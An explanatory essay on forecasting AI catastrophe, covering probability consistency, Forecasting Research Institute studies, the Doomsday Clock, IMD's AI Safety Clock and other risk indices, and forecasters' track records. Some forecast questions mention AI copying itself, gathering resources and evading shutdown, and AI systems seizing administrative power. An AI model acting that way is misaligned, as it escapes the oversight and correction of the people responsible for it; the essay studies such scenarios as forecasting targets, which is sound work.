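Her estimate will probably rise to 50%, and the smaller chance of a larger drop, to 10%, balances that. If she says 10% today because the new model doesn't feel real to her yet, but would say 50% once she encountered it, her estimates are inconsistent.

This limits how much anyone can expect their estimate to change. The chance that an estimate will ever grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should expect at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%. The limit also applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should expect at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

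We can also work out a minimum for a person's current estimate from the evidence she says would convince her. Suppose a sceptic would raise her estimate to 1% if a leading scientific journal published the argument for doom, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will. Then her estimate today can't be below 0.1%, which is 10% of 1%.

Carlsmith noticed this mistake in his own forecast. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that, once such AI existed, he would give humanity a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By his own rule, he should have given such an increase at most a 50% chance. He advises people in this position to admit that the old number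 was wrong rather than keep the new one low for consistency.

A quiet stretch should sometimes make a consistent person slightly more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which a boat heads down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If the boat passes that point and there is no sign, the risk rises to 10%. This differs from treating calm as proof of danger, because the passengers knew beforehand what the sign would mean, and seeing it would have cut their risk to zero. The missing sign also couldn't justify raising the risk to 50%.

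### Looking for evidence before 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to get people with opposite views to name such signs in advance. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The definition is precise, but nobody could confirm that a collapse met it until a million years had passed.

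The two groups read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small changes did not all come from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk.

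Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This kind of stubbornness is also normal among academics. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, reports that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

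Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave close to a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, so a century without such a catastrophe would not surprise these sceptics.

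The participants then proposed events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how each would change their forecasts. The table gives some of the medians. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Risk by 2100 if it does: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
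| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |

The event in the top row did most to bring the groups together. It depends on what is found by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers find the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate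 would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's views into a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities, and report an expected gap of 21.48 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7. Either way, one of the best questions they found would remove only about one point, or 5%, of the disagreement. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participants becoming less worried if testers found nothing, rather than from both sides moving toward each other.

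The effect is so small for several reasons. Events before 2030 can reveal only so much about 2100. The sceptics also started so low that they could not consistently expect to move far. Starting at 0.1%, they could give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. The groups also cared about different things. Concerned participants looked for progress in making AI safe, while sceptics looked for lethal technologies and real attempts by AI to seize power. For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That could reflect trust in colleagues who will have seen new evidence, but it is much less useful than naming the evidence.

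People may not know whether an event would raise or lower their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, the concerned group's median forecast of the risk if such disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a longer version, it was 17%, lower than the 25% they started with. Either answer is defensible, because disasters would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. Someone who hasn't decided beforehand which effect would matter more could use the same disaster to justify raising or lowering their forecast.

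The institute also looked for better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for a chain of events that could lead to extinction by AI, and for a new estimate of the risk after each event. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events in which each branch has its own probability. The researchers then turned the answers into 75 questions with written rules for deciding the outcome.

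A vague fear, such as AI systems taking over administrative power, can be made testable. The answer to one question on this subject is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several specified things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average. They said they would multiply their estimates by an average of 13 if the answer were yes.

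McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by how much people expected the answers to change their estimates. On a scale where 100% means learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction, the question about administrative power scored 3.55%. The best of the popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

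That is a real improvement on a very low starting point, but it is based on only eight forecasters. One person with a strong opinion could raise a question's average, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from the answer. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public in August 2024, so a larger group can now forecast them.

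Most of the questions from the 2023 project resolve in 2030, which will show whose short-term forecasts were better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much the results should affect trust in the same forecasters' estimates for 2100.

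## How have earlier risk indices and clocks performed?

Most of Rosenberg and colleagues' questions about AI resolve in 2030, but some risk measures are already old enough to check against events. The Doomsday Clock has existed since 1947. Other organisations ranked countries or dangers shortly before a pandemic or a wave of revolutions tested their rankings.

### Grading an index

An index usually has no Brier score because it doesn't give probabilities. To grade one, an analyst first chooses an outcome that bad readings should precede, such as the start of a civil war, and a lead time, such as one year. The lead time is needed because an index that worsens only after the fighting starts hasn't predicted the war. The analyst then compares the index with a simple rule that requires no knowledge of the subject.

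The base rate is one such rule. Another is the no-change rule, which predicts that next year will be like this year and is hard to beat. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war, and over the following year two of those wars end and four new ones begin. The no-change rule is right about 94 countries, but it misses all four new wars, which a government would most like to know about in advance. An index can look accurate just by giving its worst scores to countries already at war, so a better test is how it ranks the 80 countries at peace.

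For a ranking, the analyst can pair each country where a war began with each country that stayed at peace, and count how often the first had the worse score. Random scores would get about half the pairs right. If a system gives probabilities, she can calculate its skill:

skill = 1 − (system's Brier score / simple rule's Brier score)

In the example, wars begin in 5% of the peaceful countries. Forecasting 5% for each of them gives a Brier score of 0.0475. A system that scores 0.038 has a skill of 0.2. A system with negative skill does worse than this base-rate forecast.

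### The Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had helped develop the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. When it became a magazine in 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock on the cover with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. She chose the time because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973. Since then, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a group of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, has made that decision.

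The board has no formula for setting the clock. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the time is a judgment about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. An artist picked the first reading for its looks and later readings are judgments about change, so the distance from midnight means little in itself. The furthest the clock has been from midnight is 17 minutes, in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. A writer in the New Statesman (2023) compared this to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99.

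The changes are hard to compare too. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, Rabinowitch moved the hands forward by four minutes. In 2025 the board moved them by one second and told readers to take even that as a sign of extreme danger. The board began considering climate change only in 2007, so the clock's reading of two minutes to midnight covered more dangers in 2018 than it did in 1953.

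No nuclear war or comparable disaster has happened since the Doomsday Clock began in 1947, so nobody can check whether low readings precede one. The nearest substitute is the clock's reading during close calls. President Kennedy later put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to all-out war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even", as UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) recounts. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the crisis, then moved back to 12 minutes in 1963.

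Kennette Benedict, who led the Bulletin until 2015, defended leaving the Doomsday Clock unchanged during the Cuban missile crisis in answers reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015). She wrote that too little was known during the crisis about the circumstances or the likely outcome. Afterwards the US and Soviet governments set up a direct telephone line and signed a treaty that ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made the world safer. Rabinowitch, too, had intended the clock to show lasting changes in the level of danger, not the ups and downs of international politics. This is a reasonable aim, but it means that a steady reading doesn't guarantee the world is safe this week.

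Two later close calls happened at very different readings. In September 1983, with the clock at four minutes to midnight, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In January 1995, with the clock at 17 minutes, its safest reading ever, the Russian military mistook a scientific rocket for a nuclear missile, and President Yeltsin had to decide whether to launch an attack. The three incidents provide no evidence that the reading distinguishes the most dangerous moments from the rest, though they are too few to show that the clock is useless, and an accident can happen in a safe year. The board also can't react to incidents that governments keep secret.

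Benedict wrote that the clock is "not a forecasting tool" and compared the Bulletin to a doctor who studies test results and symptoms before making a diagnosis. Doctors, however, can learn what happened to thousands of earlier patients with the same test results. The board's statements do contain forecasts, despite Benedict's description. In 2015 and 2016 it warned that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", without giving a number or a deadline.

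If the clock is a warning, a fairer test is whether anyone acts on it. Benedict credited the absence of nuclear war partly to leaders who had heeded warnings, though she offered no evidence that the clock itself had influenced them. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board complained that major countries had not heeded the previous year's warning and had become more aggressive.

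Readers can learn very little about AI in particular from the 2026 reading. The board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight because of nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats, AI and the rise of autocratic governments, but did not say how much each contributed to the change. The board was worried about AI's use in the military, in disinformation and in designing new pathogens. Yet the headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) attributed the danger to unregulated AI and "mirror life" (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and left out nuclear weapons and the climate.

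### The AI Safety Clock

IMD modelled its AI Safety Clock on the Doomsday Clock. It set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and said it was meant "to raise awareness, not alarm" (IMD, 2024). Midnight was the point at which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a broadly capable AI system, could inflict significant harm on humanity while acting without human oversight. A year later, IMD (2025) described midnight as the moment when AGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. These are different events, since people could lose control of a system well before it did any harm. Because both definitions describe what "could" happen, nobody can test whether midnight has arrived.

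IMD collects information from more than 1,000 websites, 3,470 news feeds and expert reports, and adds its own research and judgment. It considers how well AI systems reason, how independently they act and how much they can affect the physical world, and then accounts for regulation. It does not publish weights or a formula for turning these into minutes. Its table of the first four readings describes each dimension in phrases, such as "early signs of agents", instead of scores, so an outsider with the same news feeds couldn't work out whether the clock should show 18 minutes or 25.

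IMD calls the estimates of people such as Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton speculative and presents its own approach as more rigorous, but its project also analyses a collection of such estimates. As IMD points out, combining independent judgments often improves accuracy. However, researchers learned this by comparing judgments with outcomes, and the AI clock has no outcome yet.

The readings themselves are public:

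| Reading | Minutes to midnight | Minutes moved per month since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | none |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 24 | 1.0 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 |

The clock still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026. In September 2025, IMD called its four-minute move the largest so far and said the year's readings highlighted "the accelerating pace of risk escalation". That move was the largest, but it also covered the longest interval, and the hand had moved more slowly than before.

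Anyone can turn these readings into a date for catastrophe. The clock moved 11 minutes in the 18 months to March 2026. At that pace, the remaining 18 minutes would take:

18 ÷ (11 / 18) ≈ 29.5 months

This puts midnight in about August 2028. A straight line fitted to all five readings gives the same month, but that isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations use the same five judgments and assume a steady pace. IMD does not give this date. It says the clock signals trends, and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery when "we're not even sure if a ticket exists".

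Small changes in the calculation move the projected date of midnight by years. Projecting from the pace of the last interval before March 2026 gives September 2030. Using the average pace since the launch again, but counting the unchanged reading of September 2026 as a sixth observation, gives December 2029. If the clock instead loses the same share of its remaining time every 18 months, it falls to about 11 minutes in September 2027 and 7 in March 2029, and never reaches midnight.

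We can test such extrapolations against the older clock's past readings. Each row of this table extends a line drawn from a high reading to a later low one.

| Doomsday Clock readings | Line reaches midnight | Clock's reading at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes in 1947, 2 minutes in 1953 | about 1956 | 2 minutes |
| 12 minutes in 1972, 3 minutes in 1984 | 1988 | 6 minutes |
| 17 minutes in 1991, 2 minutes in 2018 | 2021 | 100 seconds |

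The people who set a clock can always move it by less than before, or move it back, so a date predicted by extending its past movements is at best a forecast of what a committee will decide. IMD named some developments that could cause its next move, including AI agents that operate continuously across organisations with little human oversight, and models that plan strategically over longer periods. This is a step towards a testable index, and the next would be to say how to measure these developments and how many minutes each is worth.

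### Health security before COVID-19

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. On 26 February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the country was ready for the new coronavirus.

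By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths from COVID-19, or about 2,500 per million people. New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th, had recorded about 10 per million. Early studies found that the mismatch extended beyond these two countries. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) concluded that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded to the pandemic. Aitken, Chin and colleagues (2020) went further, describing the index in their paper's title as predictive of the COVID-19 burden "but in the opposite direction".

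However, those comparisons were biased against the index in two ways. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and count deaths more completely. Suppose everyone in two countries catches a virus that kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else. People over 65 make up 20% of the first country and 4% of the second, so the first loses 0.24% of its population and the second about 0.09%. If the second also records only a third of its deaths, the first country's official death rate is about eight times the second's, even though the two protected their people equally poorly.

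*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for both problems. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted them for each country's mix of ages. After these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Some of the index's makers were among the study's authors, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

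Another large study, published in *The Lancet*, covered 177 countries and also adjusted for age, among other things (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022). It found no clear link between pandemic preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right. The index probably measures something useful about a country's ability to limit deaths, but the evidence is too weak to show that the top-ranked country was safe.

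The index's makers also warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only 40.2. That warning proved much more accurate than the country ranking, but Trump used the ranking and ignored the warning. A reader might similarly take comfort from an AI company's first place in a safety ranking where every company does badly.

### Fragile states and global risks

The Fund for Peace, a research organisation in Washington, publishes the Fragile States Index, an annual measure of how close states are to breakdown. It was called the Failed States Index until 2014. Each country gets up to 10 points on each of 12 indicators, such as economic decline and the strength of public services, so the worst possible total is 120.

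The 2010 edition covered 177 countries. Protests that began in Tunisia that December helped to bring down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen over the next 14 months. The index had ranked Yemen among the 20 most fragile states, and Egypt and Syria, where a civil war began in 2011, at around fiftieth. Neither Tunisia nor Libya was among the hundred most fragile.

Libya's score rose by about 16 points in the 2012 edition, after its civil war. The increase was useful as a description of the country's condition, but it came too late to predict the war.

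This test has a weakness, because critics chose the Arab Spring after it had surprised almost everyone. A fairer test would use every edition of the index and every country. The index might do reasonably well on it, since many states near the top of its list suffer violence year after year, but the no-change rule would do well for the same reason. To show that the index improves on this rule, its makers would have to predict which stable countries will become unstable, which the index failed to do for Tunisia and Libya.

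The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2020* appeared on 15 January 2020, about two weeks after the first reports of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The Forum had asked hundreds of business leaders, officials and academics to rate global risks over the next ten years. Infectious diseases ranked tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. A year later, during the pandemic, they ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood.

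One pandemic doesn't prove the 2020 ranking wrong, because participants ranked dangers without giving probabilities. Someone could have thought a pandemic quite likely and still put ten other dangers above it. The leap in the next report is more revealing, since specialists had already warned of a respiratory pandemic for decades. Ratings of a ten-year risk should not change that much in a year unless people had badly misjudged it before. The survey apparently captured participants' current worries better than it predicted what came next.

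### Conflict forecasts that publish their scores

Some researchers who study political violence give probabilities and check them. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues described a model that used only a few facts about each country, including its type of government, its infant mortality and whether its neighbours were at war. The model separated countries that became unstable from those that did not with over 80% accuracy, two years in advance.

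This is a success, but it is less useful to a government than it sounds. Suppose that instability begins in 2% of cases, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of both stable and unstable cases. Among 1,000 cases, it catches 16 of the 20 outbreaks of instability but also gives 196 false alarms. Only 7.5% of its warnings come true, so a country with a warning is nearly four times as likely as the average country to become unstable, but still very likely to remain stable.

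Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which issues forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. These forecasts include the probability that fighting will kill at least 25 people in a given country in a given month. Hundreds of them resolve every year, so anyone can measure their calibration and compare them with the no-change rule.

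The ViEWS team also ran a competition on a harder question, how much violence in Africa would rise or fall between October 2020 and March 2021. Because participants had to forecast changes, they could not score well just by naming the countries with long wars. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) report in *United They Stand* that a simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry.

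Outbreaks of war in peaceful countries remain the hardest to predict. The economists Mueller and Rauh call this the "hard problem" in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022). A recent war is an excellent predictor of more fighting, but a country at peace has no such signal. Mueller and Rauh summarised more than four million newspaper articles by topic and found that changes in the mix of topics helped to identify peaceful countries at risk. An AI catastrophe would be even harder to predict, because they could train their system on earlier outbreaks of war and there are no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from.

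Unlike the clocks, which can't be graded, these systems have succeeded because their makers chose events that happen often, defined what counts, and published the results even when they were disappointing. A forecaster of AI risk could do the same for smaller events, for example by forecasting how many AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost more than a given amount in the next year.

### What failed doomsday predictions prove

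Sceptics about AI risk often point to a long list of predicted disasters that never came, and argue that the people who now predict doom from AI are probably wrong too. William Miller's followers expected the Second Coming in October 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Von Foerster's formula gave an infinite population in November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

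The argument has some force, because intelligent people, including scientists who use equations, can be sincerely certain of a disaster that doesn't happen. Someone's confidence that doom is coming is therefore not strong evidence that it is.

Scott Alexander answers a popular version of the argument, based on old panics about coffee, in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He objects that people have also worried about things that did happen, so a list of only false alarms, or only correct warnings, can't show which group AI belongs to. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. Experts had warned for years that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina did so in 2005.

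A better sceptical argument would be that the misses greatly outnumber the hits, but it requires a count, and the result depends on whose predictions are counted. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts the chance of a first success after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). That chance is 4.5% after 20 failed prophecies and 0.5% after 200. Counting every sect that ever set a date makes the lower figure easy to reach, but those predictions have little in common with a claim about how a particular technology works.

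A reader could not learn how dangerous AI is even from a long and fair list. In an earlier essay, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), Alexander imagines a volcanologist who always reports that the volcano will not erupt. She is almost always right, but a rock with her answer painted on it would be just as useful. If people predict doom equally often whether or not a danger is real, their predictions are not evidence either way. The reader should then return to her earlier estimate, whether high or low, and look at the danger itself. On that view, Robins was right to drop his reduction for failed prophecies.

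Any list of past extinction predictions that people can read contains only failures, because nobody would have survived a correct one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call a related effect the "anthropic shadow". They argue that people who estimate the frequency of disasters from their own past will tend to underestimate how often disasters occur that would have prevented them from existing.

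Survival can still be evidence. A man who points a revolver at his head, pulls the trigger ten times and survives has good reason to think it was empty, even though he could not have observed the alternative. Likewise, humanity's survival is some evidence that the dangers it has already faced were less deadly than the most pessimistic people said, though philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. But the man has learned nothing about a different revolver, and the failure of predictions about comets, overpopulation or the Second Coming is similarly weak evidence about advanced AI.

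The problem doesn't arise with disasters that leave survivors, because people can record both the warnings that came true and the ones that did not. To estimate how often warnings about new technologies are right, a researcher could collect warnings that experts published about, say, asbestos, leaded petrol, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, choosing the warnings before looking up what happened.

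## Who has forecast AI well, and can a record vouch for a rare catastrophe?

Researchers can also grade people by collecting their predictions about AI and waiting for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one large exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The medians of 0.38% and 3% for extinction by AI came from this tournament. Nobody can check those figures yet, but the participants also answered questions about the next few years.

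### The tournament's first grades

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had done far better than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

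| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When an event happens, the logarithmic score gives a forecast of 2.3% a penalty of 3.8 points and a forecast of 8.6% a penalty of 2.5. Somebody who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would have received a penalty of only 0.7. But the four results are closer to one test than to four, because they all resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models.

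The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

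Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the worst, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the third-worst student in a class of a hundred would be. On questions a few years ahead, then, people with either kind of competence forecast much better than people with only a general education.

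Yet individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgment, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Medians help because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so they cannot remove an error that everybody shares. When nearly everyone gives an event less than 10%, so does the median. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most forecasters might have the same biases about extinction.

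### Accuracy and alarm

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had agreed about these risks, readers would have had a reason to trust their estimates. As it is, readers cannot use accuracy on the 38 questions to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

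This was a weak test. It had only 38 questions, spread over several subjects, so luck had a large effect on each person's score, and that pulls the measured correlation towards zero. The test could therefore have missed a real link between skill and long-run judgment.

On the AI questions, superforecasters were the most surprised by progress. They were also the least worried about extinction, and they may have been wrong about that too, but underestimating AI's speed doesn't show that they underestimated its danger. In the institute's later collaboration between sceptics and worried experts, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would raise their median risk from 0.12% to 0.13%. Faster progress could also add to the danger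 by leaving people less time to prepare, but none of the 38 questions tests that.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by the result. However, someone who sincerely expected the danger to arrive late would make the same forecasts. The most concerned participants also overestimated how high others would put the long-run risk from AI, which is harder to excuse after four months of discussion with them, though this was a mistake about other people's views rather than about AI.

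### Progress ahead of schedule

Forecasters went on underestimating AI after 2022. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts and also surveys superforecasters and the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In April and May 2026 it asked about AI's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

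The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. Similarly, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By early March the estimate was already about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

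Mathematics produced the largest misses. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous open questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. The experts on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 saw only a 5% chance of this happening that year. AI appears to have solved one in September, although fully validating the result could take several years.

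In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) collects many such misses, including the 7% chance he gave, as a member of the panel, that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. By his count, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Todd chose the comparisons, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. But his list also includes a success for the cautious side, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

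The track records of reassuring forecasters need checking as much as those of alarming ones. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines a prominent critic of the AI industry, who predicted trouble for Google's revenue because he believed an executive had damaged its search engine. But according to the review, YouTube and Google's cloud business could keep revenue growing even if search did not.

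AIRO's estimates of catastrophic losses come from AI systems, which have become good forecasters. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. But Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere have underestimated its progress every year. A program's success at forecasting elections and wars is therefore weak support for its estimates about AI.

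### AI 2027 and its authors' own marks

Daniel Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, posted a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He predicted that chatbots would be popular and that AI would match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta's program Cicero played it at a strong human level in 2022, so he was too cautious on this point. Readers tend to remember the correct predictions in a scenario like this, so judging its accuracy requires checking all of them.

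Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland have made such a count for *AI 2027*, the scenario they published with colleagues in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), they divided the actual speed of change by the predicted speed for each measurable prediction. A result of 1 means that change was as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They put the overall figure at about 0.65 in February 2026 and raised it to about 0.75 in July, after more data came in.

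| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |

The software forecast was further off than it looks. The best score at the time was already 72%, so AI achieved only about a fifth of the predicted gain.

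Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and some grades depend on choices they made. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Combining the predictions by category gave overall figures between 0.58 and 0.66, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They used the harsher figure in their headline and disclosed the error, which makes their grades more credible.

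Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much worse verdict on AI 2027 using different data, from OpenAI and Google, on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the scenario implied tasks 111 times as long as those OpenAI recorded and 114 times as long as Google's. A slower pace alone cannot explain this gap. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times in 18 months, compared with about 3.4 times at three quarters of that pace, so the results differ by a factor of about two. The scenario's accelerating growth widens the gap a little, but most of it probably comes from differences in the tasks. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, which office work often lacks.

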